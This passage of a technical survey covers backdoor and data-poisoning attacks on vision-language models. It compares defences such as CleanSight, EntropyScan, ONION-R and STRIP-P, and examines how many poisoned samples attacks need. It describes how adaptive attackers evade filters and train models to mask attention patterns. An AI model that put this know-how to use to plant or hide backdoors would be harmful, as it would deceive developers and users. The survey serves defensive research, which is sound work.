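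Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the filter works. One test used MP-Nav, an attack similar to Shadowcast that selects its concepts and pictures more carefully. Altering the pictures to evade the filter lowered the share it caught from 100% to 75%, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 94% to 4%. This supports the idea that hiding the pattern weakens the attack. However, an attack on an image search model evaded the filter without becoming weaker. Using two alternative wordings reduced the share caught from 100% to 13%, and the attack succeeded about a third of the time before filtering, slightly more often than the original.

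Removing most of the poisoned samples may not be enough to protect contrastive models. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned samples in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons captions, yet the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a follow-up test, removing every poisoned sample cut the rate to 1.6%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working. RoCLIP, which changes the pairing of images and texts during training, nearly eliminated the same attack but lowered accuracy on clean data by about 18 points.

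### Studying how the model responds to each sample

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and look for samples that it processes in an unusual way. Jain and colleagues describe an older method of this kind, called spectral signatures, which looks for samples that stand out along unusual directions in the model's internal vectors. *GradSentry* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning language models. It examines each sample's gradient and finds that the gradients of poisoned samples spread over more directions than those of clean ones. The method is for text data, so its results don't show how well it would find poisoned pictures.

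Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, developed a method for vision-language models called Believe Your Eyes. It uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much each image vector contributes when the model produces a token. In a model with a patch backdoor, much of the attention concentrates on the patch whenever it appears. The method works as follows:

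1. Fine-tune the model on all the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor in them.
2. Run the model on every training sample and measure, in each layer, how widely attention spreads over the image as the answer begins.
3. Keep only the layers in which these measurements form two clearly separate groups.
4. Average the measurements over those layers for each sample, sort the samples into two groups, and remove the group with the more concentrated attention.
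5. Fine-tune again on the remaining samples.

The measure of spread is the entropy

$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^{(l)} \log A_t^{(l)}$$

where $A_t^{(l)}$ is the share of attention that layer $l$ gives to image region $t$. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 regions, but four are enough for an example. If each gets a quarter of the attention, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one gets 97% and the others 1% each, it is

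$$-0.97\log 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx 0.17$$

To choose the layers, Rong and colleagues fit two bell curves to the entropies in each one. They keep a layer if the distance between the curves' means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is large enough compared with their standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

$$\frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} \ge 2$$

When the researchers set this threshold to 0, so that every layer counted, precision fell to 48%, and at 3 no layer qualified. They checked the choice of 2 on data where they already knew which samples were poisoned, information a real defender doesn't have.

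The main experiment used ScienceQA, a set of illustrated multiple-choice science questions. Rong and colleagues poisoned about 622 of the 6,218 training samples (10%) by adding a small patch and replacing the answer with "Backdoor Attack!". The table gives the results on LLaVA-1.5.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square in the centre | 98.8% | 94.7% | 0.05% |
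| Black square in random positions | 92.9% | 93.1% | 0.19% |
| Checkerboard patch | 80.1% | 95.8% | 0.04% |
| Several scattered patches | 78.8% | 88.6% | 1.16% |

For the central black square, these rates mean that the filter removed about 589 poisoned samples and only 7 clean ones. Attack success fell from 97.3% to 0.05%, even though about 33 poisoned samples remained. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 91.7% to 89.6%. The filter was less precise for the checkerboard and the scattered patches, but this meant losing only about 150 clean samples, or less than 3% of the clean data.

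The method was less effective on a second model, InternVL2.5, where the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of tests after filtering. On a dataset of satellite images, the filter missed about 2 of 1,000 poisoned samples, yet the attack still succeeded in 7.2% of tests. So few missed samples seem unlikely to explain that rate, and Rong and colleagues don't offer another reason.

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes repairing suspect samples instead of deleting them. The models it studies write an answer by refining it as a whole, and a few influential image vectors often activate the backdoor. The method hides those vectors, has the compromised model answer each training question again, and fine-tunes it on the new answers. This keeps all the images and questions, but replaces clean answers as well as poisoned ones with the model's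 own.

Rong and colleagues tested only patch triggers, and the planted answer was always the same. Reading the answers would also have exposed these samples, since the clean answers in ScienceQA are single letters. There are reasons to expect the method to be less effective in harder cases, where the text shows no sign of poisoning.

A faint overlay covers the whole picture, so a model may respond to it without concentrating its attention anywhere. The heatmaps in *BackdoorVLM* weakly support this. Shadowcast has no trigger, and a model that names the wrong politician would presumably still rely on the face. In an attack like BadToken, the planted word can come late in an otherwise normal answer. *Believe Your Eyes* measures attention only at the first token, when the model may not yet have done anything unusual.

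Li and colleagues' 19 attacks don't include the Hello Kitty overlay either. A curator could probably find its poisoned samples by their repeated refusals, but it is unknown how well any of these filters would find them from the pictures.

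## Which attacks show in the finished model, its inputs or its answers?

Defenders who have no training data to filter can still check a model's inputs and answers and, if they have its parameters, the model itself.

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) argues that researchers have greatly overestimated the stealth of backdoors in vision-language models. The paper adapts two older tests, one for text and one for image classifiers, and uses them to expose several well-known attacks. Both tests examine the model's answers, so a defender doesn't need the parameters or the training data.

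### Words that don't fit the answer

TrojVLM and VLOOD, two of the training-level attacks described earlier, insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption. A typical phrase is "Bad model with backdoor injection", which has nothing to do with the photograph. A separate language model can measure how badly such words fit by calculating the answer's perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\Big)$$

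Here $s$ is an answer of $N$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the judging model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. Odd sentences tend to score higher than ordinary ones.

ONION, a defence from 2021 against odd trigger words in users' prompts, deletes one word at a time and measures how much the perplexity falls:

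$$F_i = \mathrm{PPL}(s) - \mathrm{PPL}(s \text{ without word } i)$$

A large positive $F_i$ means the text reads more naturally without word $i$. The method works poorly against a planted phrase, probably because deleting one word leaves the rest of the phrase in place.

The new version, ONION-R, repeatedly removes the word with the highest score and scores the remaining words again. It stops when all the scores have the same sign, a pattern that Tran and Nguyen observed in ordinary sentences. Then it deletes everything between the first and last removed words, which takes out whatever remains of the phrase. With this filter, TrojVLM's success rate fell from 98.2% to 1.8%, and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

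These figures measure how rarely the planted phrase survived, but not how many clean answers lost words, so ONION-R's false positive rate is unknown. The planted phrases were also easy to catch. ONION-R skips any answer with a perplexity of 100 or less, and a polite refusal or a smooth advertisement may well score below that. The car dealer's "light scratches, no repair needed" is false but ordinary English, so the filter would be unlikely to remove any of it.

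### Answers that don't change with the picture

A fluent answer is still suspicious if the model gives it for every image. STRIP, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, checks for this by mixing the input with other images. The predicted class of a clean image usually changes when another image is mixed in. If the image contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the class stays the same.

STRIP-P applies this idea to vision-language models. It mixes the input $x$ with five random pictures at equal strength,

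$$x'_j = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,x_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

and has the model answer the same question about each mixture. Then it calculates the perplexity of the five answers. Five different answers tend to have different perplexities, while five copies of one sentence all have the same one, so a low variance suggests a backdoor.

STRIP-P would probably catch the dealer's backdoor if the green sticker, faded to half strength, still made the model answer "light scratches, no repair needed". A trigger that is already faint may not work as well after the same fading. The Hello Kitty overlay, for example, starts at a fifth of full strength and would drop to a tenth.

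Perplexity is an indirect way to compare answers, because two unrelated sentences can have the same perplexity. Tran and Nguyen's text refers to the variance of the five values, but their published algorithm takes the mean. A test based on the mean could flag an input whose five answers are all different, if each is easy to predict.

In the paper's charts, STRIP-P separates nearly all poisoned images from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast. The paper doesn't report true or false positive rates. The AnyDoor result makes sense because that attack makes the model produce a fixed text, which stays much the same when another picture is mixed in.

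The Shadowcast result is puzzling because that attack has no trigger to distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones. Tran and Nguyen list its trigger as "noise" but never define a poisoned Shadowcast input. They may have used the faint changes from the training images as a trigger, which would make it a different attack. They did retrain Shadowcast for a purpose of their own elsewhere in the paper.

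In the original attack, the model's answers still describe the photograph, so mixing in an image of a beach or a street should change them and leave STRIP-P with little to detect. Their result is therefore not good evidence that STRIP-P catches Shadowcast as Xu and colleagues designed it.

### Answers that depend on the picture

Planted answers that vary with the image can escape both tests. Tran and Nguyen demonstrate this with their training-level attack, Phantasia, which makes the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. In their main experiments, the model answered a request for a caption with an advertising slogan about the scene, and a factual question with the picture's main colours.

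ONION-R removed no words from Phantasia's answers. STRIP-P flagged the attack only when the answers had an unusual form for the task, such as a two-word reply to a request for a description. This suggests that STRIP-P's results depend partly on the style of an answer, as expected from a test that uses perplexity.

The type of answer probably matters more here than the training method. Tran and Nguyen retrained four other attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD, to answer the attacker's question in the same way. A language model judged that all four did so on every triggered picture in the captioning tests. These retrained versions should be hard to detect for the same reason as Phantasia, although nobody ran the two tests on them.

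An answer that passes an automatic test can still look wrong to the person who asked. Someone who asks how many people are in a photograph will notice if the model replies "blue and white". Tran and Nguyen also describe a subtler case, in which a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest. A passenger might not notice that error until too late, but they didn't test this hypothetical case.

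CBV, the strictly clean-label backdoor, also produces varied answers. Guo and colleagues ran STRIP on it and found that the scores of triggered and clean pictures largely overlapped. They attribute this to the trigger, which they describe as imperceptible and semantically integrated into the picture. A simpler explanation is that the model writes "dog" for "person" and describes everything else as usual, so its answer changes whenever STRIP mixes in another picture. Repeating the test with a plain patch as the trigger and the same word swap would show whether the type of trigger matters.

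An attacker who plants one fixed sentence thus risks detection in the answers as well as in the training data.

### Attention that moves from the prompt to the image

CleanSight, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, examines each input while the model processes it. The operator needs access to the model's attention weights but doesn't have to retrain the model.

In the middle layers of an ordinary vision-language model, the image vectors receive much less attention than the words of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this, with the image vectors that contain the trigger drawing attention away from the prompt. They call this effect "attention stealing".

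They also tested whether this shift causes the planted behaviour or only accompanies it. When they spread the model's attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still there. Disturbing the pixels barely reduced the attack's success rate. This is fairly strong evidence that the backdoor depends on the shift in attention.

CleanSight measures the shift with a ratio:

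$$S^{l,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{l,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_j^{l,h}}$$

The weight $\alpha_j^{l,h}$ is the attention that vector $j$ receives in layer $l$ from head $h$, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. If the image receives 20% of the attention and the prompt 50%, the ratio of image to prompt attention is 0.4. If a trigger swaps these shares, the ratio rises to 2.5.

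For LLaVA-1.5, CleanSight calculates the ratio for every head in three middle layers, where information from the image begins to influence the text. It puts the results in a list $s$ and compares them with the same ratios for 200 clean inputs:

$$d(s) = \left\lVert \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain the mean and standard deviation of each ratio on the clean inputs. Dividing by $\sigma$ prevents heads that always vary a lot from dominating the score. CleanSight flags an input if its score is above the 99th percentile of the clean scores.

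This threshold should flag about 1% of similar clean inputs. In tests with three triggers, however, the false positive rate was between 2% and 5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 clean requests a day would have 200 to 500 false alarms daily.

These false alarms do little harm because CleanSight hides the image vectors that received unusually high attention and lets the model continue, instead of rejecting the input. For the model with a patch backdoor, accuracy on clean questions fell only from 62.9% to 62.6%. The defense depends on hiding the right vectors, since removing 90% of the image vectors at random left the attacks almost fully effective.

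### Six attacks and two defences

Zhang and colleagues compared CleanSight with several methods that clean the picture before it reaches the model, including ZIP (Shi and colleagues, 2023). ZIP blurs the picture and removes its colour to destroy any trigger, then uses a diffusion model to restore what was lost. It does this to every picture, without trying to detect which ones are suspicious.

The table gives the success rates on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The planted text was the same sentence in every attack. It replaced the answer in the first four attacks and appeared within the answer in TrojVLM and VLOOD.

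| Attack | No defence | ZIP | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended (faint cartoon overlay) | 100.0% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| ISSBA (hidden text string) | 98.8% | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 100.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| TrojVLM | 100.0% | 85.9% | 3.1% |
| VLOOD | 100.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the defence. With ZIP, warping is by far the easiest attack to stop, while the patch usually survives. A person looking at the pictures would notice the patch but not the warping. ZIP probably stops warping because the attack consists of small shifts in fine detail, which the diffusion model redraws. A patch is more like an object, so some of it may survive the blurring and reappear in the restored picture.

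ZIP's effect also depended on the task. It reduced the patch's success rate only to 80.5% on these questions, but to 34.3% on COCO captions.

TrojVLM was the hardest attack for CleanSight on three of the four datasets, including VQAv2, although its success rate against CleanSight never exceeded 4.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from TrojVLM's extra loss term, which preserves the meaning of the original answer. The model still has to use the prompt and the rest of the picture, so its attention may shift less.

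This explanation is incomplete, because VLOOD has a similar term and CleanSight stopped it completely on both sets of questions. The difference is also small. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests about 256 test inputs per attack, so 3.1% would be eight successes.

CleanSight also works on models other than LLaVA-1.5. It reduced the success rate of the patch, Blended and ISSBA attacks to zero on InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, the largest with 32 billion parameters. When the attacker trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, at most 5.1% of the attacks succeeded with CleanSight in use.

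Zhang and colleagues then tested attackers who know how CleanSight works and train the backdoored model to make its attention look normal. In nine such tests, CleanSight flagged at least 92% of the triggered inputs, and the attack succeeded at most 7.4% of the time. Attackers can't easily hide the model's attention to the trigger, because the backdoor works by drawing attention there. Training the model to hide it sometimes weakened the backdoor, and in the most extreme case the attack succeeded only 52.7% of the time without any defence.

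Other kinds of attack may not work in this way. All six attacks in the main comparison use an image trigger, plant a fixed sentence and poison half of the training set. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Shadowcast, CBV or any attack with a two-part trigger. A model that has learned to misname a politician has no trigger to attend to, so CleanSight would probably not flag the photograph.

Tran and Nguyen expect Phantasia to evade attention-based defences because their attention maps show the model attending to relevant objects in the picture and not to the trigger, but they didn't test such a defence. CleanSight might do better than they expect, since it measures how attention divides between the image and the prompt. A model that ignores the user's question may well give the prompt less attention than usual, even if it attends to relevant parts of the picture.

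### Comparing a model with its official version

CleanSight can flag a triggered input only when one arrives, so it can't show beforehand whether a newly downloaded model contains a backdoor. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a check for backdoors that uses only pictures without a trigger. They found that planting a backdoor changes how the model distributes its attention even over these pictures.

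EntropyScan needs the suspect model's parameters, about 200 clean pictures and an official, benign model with the same architecture, but it doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

For each picture, the method takes the attention that the image vectors receive in the first layer of the language model and rescales it so that the shares $p_j$ add up to 1. It then measures how widely the attention spreads with a quantity called the Tsallis entropy, which in the version that Ge and colleagues use is

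$$H = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

Four regions with equal shares give 0.75, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.06. Believe Your Eyes applies a similar measure to single training samples, whereas EntropyScan compares two whole models.

The comparison works as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy for every picture in both the official model and the suspect model.
2. Measure how far each value lies from the official model's typical value, in units of the official model's standard deviation.
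3. Calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen picture deviates more in the suspect model than in the official one.
4. Report a backdoor if the AUC is at least 0.8. Two models that behave alike should score about 0.5.

Ge and colleagues tested 96 poisoned models and 96 clean counterparts trained with the same settings but without poisoned samples. This control matters because any fine-tuning changes a model's attention somewhat. EntropyScan flagged none of the clean models.

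The table compares it with activation clustering, an older method adapted for this test. Activation clustering sorts the internal image vectors of both models into two groups and checks whether the groups correspond to the two models.

| Attack | Model | Detected by EntropyScan | Average AUC | Detected by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, wrong names | LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 0.852 | 9.4% |
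| Shadowcast, wrong opinions | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.8% | 0.926 | 0.0% |
| ImgTrojan, first version | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 0.987 | 93.8% |
| ImgTrojan, second version | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 0.998 | 84.4% |
| VL-Trojan, four encoders | Otter | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

The Shadowcast result is the most surprising. Filters that compare text with images miss Shadowcast's poisoned samples, but EntropyScan detected about 91% of the models poisoned with them. (Ge and colleagues give a recall of 95.35% in their text, which doesn't match their table.) Most of the undetected models were probably trained on very few poisoned samples.

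Ge and colleagues also describe Shadowcast as having an invisible trigger. This mistake doesn't affect the EntropyScan result, because EntropyScan uses only clean pictures, so the result is much easier to interpret than the one for STRIP-P.

VL-Trojan was the easiest attack to detect with both methods, and Shadowcast was the hardest. The experimental setup may partly explain this order, since VL-Trojan was the only attack on Otter and used a training set more than six times as large as Shadowcast's.

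EntropyScan's performance on models that people actually download is less certain. The experiment's clean and poisoned models differed only in the poison. Adapting LLaVA-1.5 to X-rays or satellite images could change its attention much more than training those clean models did, and EntropyScan might then report a backdoor that isn't there. Because EntropyScan requires an official model, it also can't be used on models that an unknown developer trained from scratch.

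An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it. When Shadowcast models were trained to imitate normal attention, the check's AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, barely above the threshold, and the attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to 70.3%. Ge and colleagues, who ran the test, interpret this as a conflict between stealth and effectiveness, but an attacker might accept the lower success rate in return for a good chance of passing the check.

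### Searching for the trigger

Defenders can also try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an artificial pattern that makes the model misbehave on almost any input. If the search finds one easily, somebody may have planted it.

AMDET, a method from *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a search of this kind to look for text triggers in the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. It can't check a model like LLaVA, which takes only CLIP's image encoder. Backdoored text encoders are still a danger to image generators and image search, and AMDET's results show a difficulty that affects trigger searches more generally.

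In a backdoored text encoder, the trigger draws attention away from the other words, and the vectors of all the tokens in the text become alike. Wang and colleagues measure this with the average similarity between the $N$ token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Texts with a trigger typically scored around 0.8, clearly higher than texts without one. AMDET isn't given the trigger, so it searches for an artificial word vector that has the same effect when inserted into ordinary texts. The vector should also change the meaning the encoder assigns to the text much more in the suspect model than in an "anchor", an official model that the defender assumes is clean. The search requires the suspect model's parameters, the anchor and about 4,000 ordinary texts, and takes five to six minutes on average.

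But clean models also contain such vectors. Wang and colleagues found them in OpenAI's official CLIP, which had no planted backdoor. An image generator given one of these vectors in its prompt produced very similar pictures whatever the rest of the text described.

AMDET tries to recognise these "natural" backdoors from the loss function that the search minimises. The loss usually rises smoothly in all directions around a planted backdoor, but is more irregular around a natural one. In tests on 3,600 models, half of them clean, AMDET detected about 89% of the backdoored models, and about 92% of the models it flagged had a backdoor.

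This precision depends on half of the models having backdoors. In one of the tests on CLIP, AMDET's recall was 91.7% and its precision 87.3%, which implies that it flagged about 13% of the clean models. If only 1 in 100 downloaded encoders had a backdoor, the precision would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.917}{0.01 \times 0.917 + 0.99 \times 0.133} \approx 6.5\%$$

About 14 of every 15 flagged encoders would then be clean.

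*TIJO* (2023) applies trigger reconstruction to models that answer questions about pictures, including models with Dual-Key's two-part trigger. The search for a trigger worked best when it covered the same type of input as the trigger. Searching the image and the text separately was ineffective against two-part triggers, while searching them jointly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones much better. Some clean models again produced results typical of a backdoor.

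Guo and colleagues report that TIJO detected only about 30% of their CBV backdoors. They attribute this to CBV's trigger, a complex pattern that is harder to reconstruct than a simple patch. The planted behaviour may also make detection harder, because a defender searching for a trigger needs some idea of the answer it should produce. With a classifier, the defender can try every class in turn, but a model that writes whole sentences could have learned to swap any word for any other.

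Guo and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors in classifiers by reconstructing a trigger for each class and checking whether any is suspiciously small. It did not detect the attack. But Neural Cleanse normally scores a model's classes, and they report separate scores for clean and triggered pictures, so it isn't clear what they measured.

### Results by attack and point of inspection

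The table combines these results with those for training data. STRIP and STRIP-P are in the last column because they compare the model's answers. An empty cell means that no result described so far covers that combination. No attack has results in all four columns.

| Attack | Training sample | Finished model | Input in use | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, fixed answer | Believe Your Eyes caught 89–96% | | CleanSight cut success to 0%, ZIP to 80.5% | |
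| Blended, fixed answer | | | CleanSight cut success to 0%, ZIP to 84.8% | |
| WaNet, fixed answer | | | CleanSight cut success to 0%, ZIP to 7.0% | |
| ISSBA, fixed answer | | | CleanSight cut success to 0%, ZIP to 74.2% | |
| ImgTrojan | | EntropyScan caught 100% | | |
| TrojVLM | CLIP filter caught 7%, TraceGuard 100% | | CleanSight cut success to 3.1%, ZIP to 85.9% | ONION-R cut success to 1.8% |
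| VLOOD | | | CleanSight cut success to 0%, ZIP to 95.3% | ONION-R cut success to 2.9% |
| VL-Trojan | CLIP filter caught 97% | EntropyScan caught 100% | | |
| Dual-Key | | TIJO's joint search separated most models | | |
| BadSem | CLIP filter caught 13%, VDC 32% | | | |
| Shadowcast | CLIP filter caught 0%, TraceGuard 2–100% depending on the encoder | EntropyScan caught about 91% | | STRIP-P result unclear |
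| CBV | CLIP filter caught 8%, TraceGuard 90%, but the attack barely worked | TIJO caught about 30% | | STRIP failed |
| Phantasia | | | | ONION-R failed, STRIP-P caught only answers of an unusual form |

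## How does the share of poisoned data change success and detectability?

Many of the detection results for image triggers come from models trained on heavily poisoned data. In CleanSight's main tests, for example, half of the 3,000 training samples contained a trigger. An attacker like the car dealer, who labels only some of a marketplace's photographs, would rarely reach that share. Some attacks need far less poison, and defences vary in how well they work when poison is rare.

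### How much poison each attack needs

The table gives success rates at low poisoning rates. Xu and colleagues measured Shadowcast, Guo and colleagues measured CBV, and Liang and colleagues tested MABA with three older triggers. The results for the moving patch and the SIG wave come from *BackdoorVLM*, and those for the corner patch come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Success |
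|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, wrong names | 30 | 0.86% of the clean set | over 60% |
| Shadowcast, wrong names | 50 | 1.4% of the clean set | over 95% on one task, over 80% on the other |
| CBV | not reported | 2% | about 60% |
| CBV | not reported | 4% | nearly 80% |
| MABA and three older triggers | about 700 | 0.2% of 350,000 | up to 97% |
| Patch in random positions, forced refusal | about 200 | 1% of the clean set | 0.0% |
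| Patch in random positions, forced refusal | about 1,000 | 5% of the clean set | 99.0% |
| SIG wave, forced refusal | about 200 | 1% of the clean set | 0.0% |
| SIG wave, forced refusal | about 1,000 | 5% of the clean set | 98.8% |
| Patch in a fixed corner, fixed sentence | 3 | 0.1% of the whole set | 0% |
| Patch in a fixed corner, fixed sentence | 30 | 1% of the whole set | 100% |

Success often jumps instead of rising gradually. The corner patch goes from complete failure to complete success somewhere between 3 and 30 samples, and the moving patch does the same between 200 and 1,000.

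With five times as much poisoned data, LLaVA-1.5 learned the SIG wave trigger almost perfectly, so it seems to be slow to learn this trigger. This undermines the suggestion in *BackdoorVLM* that the models are robust against such triggers.

Even with more poison, success varies with the attack's aim. At 5%, the wave succeeded in 92.3% of tests for false perception but only 68.3% for the swapped concept. In tests of removed safety refusals, the model complied with 66.1% of requests with the wave and 16.3% without it, so the wave didn't cause all of the compliance. The Hello Kitty overlay already worked at 1%, and raising the share to 5% added little. Its success rose from 97.3% to 99.4% for forced refusal and from 70.2% to 77.8% for the swapped concept.

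Shadowcast also worked on a second model, MiniGPT-v2, where 50 samples were enough for a success rate above 50% on all four tasks. Success dropped when Xu and colleagues made the pictures with a different model from the one under attack. Adding samples generally raised it again, except on the junk-food task with pictures made on MiniGPT-v2, where it didn't consistently help.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding more poison worsens a model's ordinary answers, so a developer can't count on test scores to reveal a heavily poisoned dataset. Guo and colleagues found that clean performance fell as they added poison, and chose 5% as a compromise. Xu and colleagues saw little change even with 200 poisoned samples beside 3,500 clean ones. In *BackdoorVLM*, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% lowered the captioning score from 126.0 to 121.5 when the trigger was a patch, but raised it from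 126.2 to 130.0 when the trigger was a cartoon overlay.

### Does the rate matter, or the count?

Guo and colleagues report the share of poisoned data only as a percentage, so their results don't show how many samples an attacker using CBV would have to poison. At 2%, that would be 60 samples in a dataset of 3,000 and 6,000 in a dataset of 300,000.

There is a simple argument that the count should matter more. Suppose a developer trains once through $N$ clean and $M$ poisoned samples, in batches of $B$. The poisoning rate is $r = M/(N+M)$, and the average gradient at each step is

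$$(1-r)\,\bar{g}_c + r\,\bar{g}_b$$

where $\bar{g}_c$ and $\bar{g}_b$ are the average gradients of clean and poisoned samples. A larger clean set lowers $r$, so the poison has less influence on each step. But a larger set also takes more steps to get through. Over the whole pass, the contribution of the poison is

$$\frac{N+M}{B}\cdot\frac{M}{N+M}\,\bar{g}_b = \frac{M}{B}\,\bar{g}_b$$

and $N$ has disappeared. If this were the full story, 200 poisoned samples would do as much in a dataset of a million as in one of 10,000.

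The argument depends on the clean samples not undoing the effect of the poisoned ones. That is roughly true for a backdoor but less safe to assume for Shadowcast, since a larger clean set may contain more samples that contradict the attack. Success should then depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean samples about the same concept.

Research on text-only language models in 2025 found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor, even as the training set grew. This supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. None of the experiments in the table tests this for vision-language models, because none keeps the number of poisoned samples fixed while changing the size of the clean set. Zhang and colleagues varied the rate, but always within a total of 3,000 samples, so the count changed too. No attack succeeded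 at 0.1%, or three poisoned samples, but the experiment can't show whether three samples were too few or 0.1% was too small a share.

Comparisons across experiments weakly suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters, not only their share. A rate of 0.2% was enough in the 350,000 examples that Liang and colleagues used. In Shadowcast's much smaller training set, 0.2% would be seven samples. Ge and colleagues, who reproduced Shadowcast to test their detector, measured an average success rate of only 16.2% with 5 samples and 21.9% with 10, so the same rate would have achieved very little there. However, the attacks and models also differed between these experiments. The strength of the trigger matters too. In another test by Liang and colleagues, at a fixed rate of 0.5%, doubling the length of a plain text trigger from 6 to 12 characters raised its success from 4.78% to 54.38%.

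A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could train the same model on 200 poisoned samples mixed with either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 clean ones, and compare the attack's success rates.

The answer matters a great deal for defenders. If an attack needs a fixed number of samples, then a larger dataset gives the attacker a better place to hide them. A reviewer who reads 300 random samples from a dataset with 1% poison will come across at least one poisoned sample with a probability of

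$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the reviewer has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample, even though the dataset contains 700. The reviewer would also have to recognise the sample as suspicious. Dataset size has less effect on a search for repeated answers, since 700 copies of one odd sentence stand out almost as clearly among 350,000 examples as among 20,000.

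### Why did one patch succeed with 30 samples and another fail with 200?

The count can't explain everything either. The two patch experiments mentioned earlier had conflicting results even though both used LLaVA-1.5 and a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| | Corner patch (CleanSight's tests) | Moving patch (*BackdoorVLM*) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 0.0% |
| Poisoned samples | 30 | about 200 |
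| Training set | 3,000 | about 20,200 |
| Width of the patch | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Position | Upper left corner | Random |
| Parts trained | Projector | Projector and language model |
| Passes through the data | Not reported | Two |
| Clean data | Short questions and answers | Captions, short questions and dialogues |
| Planted answer | A fixed sentence | A fixed refusal |

At 1%, *BackdoorVLM* tested only one of these differences, training length. More passes helped, so two were evidently too few for the moving patch. But this doesn't explain why the corner patch worked. Two passes through 200 poisoned samples present the trigger 400 times. Matching that with 30 samples would take more than 13 passes, which is possible but unusually long for a training run.

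The position of the patch is a more promising explanation. Lyu and colleagues' comparison of fixed and random positions doesn't rule it out, because an advantage that disappears when 10% of the data is poisoned could still be decisive at 1%, where the model has far fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

The effect of the choice of trained parts is also hard to assess, because the comparison in *BackdoorVLM* used 5% poison and didn't include Zhang and colleagues' approach of training only the projector. Another of the benchmark's results suggests that the training method can matter. Training the projector and language model with LoRA, rather than updating all their parameters, raised the patch's success from 59.5% to 93.6% for false perception and from 64.8% to 82.3% for the swapped concept. Training fewer parameters may also help a model learn a patch from very few samples, but nobody has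 checked this at 1%.

Nor has anyone tested the size of the clean set. By the gradient argument, it shouldn't matter much for a backdoor. The kind of clean data might matter more, because the loss counts the tokens of the answers. Suppose that clean answers are two tokens long and the planted sentence is eight. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, they contain

$$\frac{8}{8 + 99 \times 2} \approx 3.9\%$$

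of all the answer tokens. If the clean answers are 100 tokens long and the planted refusal is 20, the share is only about 0.2%. When training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, the same 1% of samples could therefore have about 20 times as much weight in a dataset of short answers as in one of long descriptions. The lengths here are made up, and *BackdoorVLM*'s clean data also include short answers, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, this would help to explain the clash, and it would mean that a poisoning rate counted in samples can be misleading.

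Chance may also have affected the results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ISSBA attack seemed to get weaker with ten times as much poison. The extra poison is unlikely to have caused this, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. Neither paper reports repeated runs for these figures.

The corner patch's fixed position seems the most likely main cause, though the trained parts and the short answers may also contribute. Randomizing the position and changing nothing else would settle much of the question.

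### Does rare poison leave a weaker trace in the model?

CleanSight's results show little sign that backdoors planted with few samples are harder to detect, which might be expected because they change the model less. For each attack, the table gives the success rate without a defence and the share of triggered inputs that CleanSight flagged.

| Poisoned samples among 3,000 | Patch: success / flagged | Blended: success / flagged | ISSBA: success / flagged |
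|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (50%) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 100% |
| 300 (10%) | 98.8% / 100% | 92.6% / 100% | 37.1% / 100% |
| 30 (1%) | 100% / 100% | 87.5% / 97% | 57.0% / 97% |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0% / not measured | 0% / not measured | 0% / not measured |

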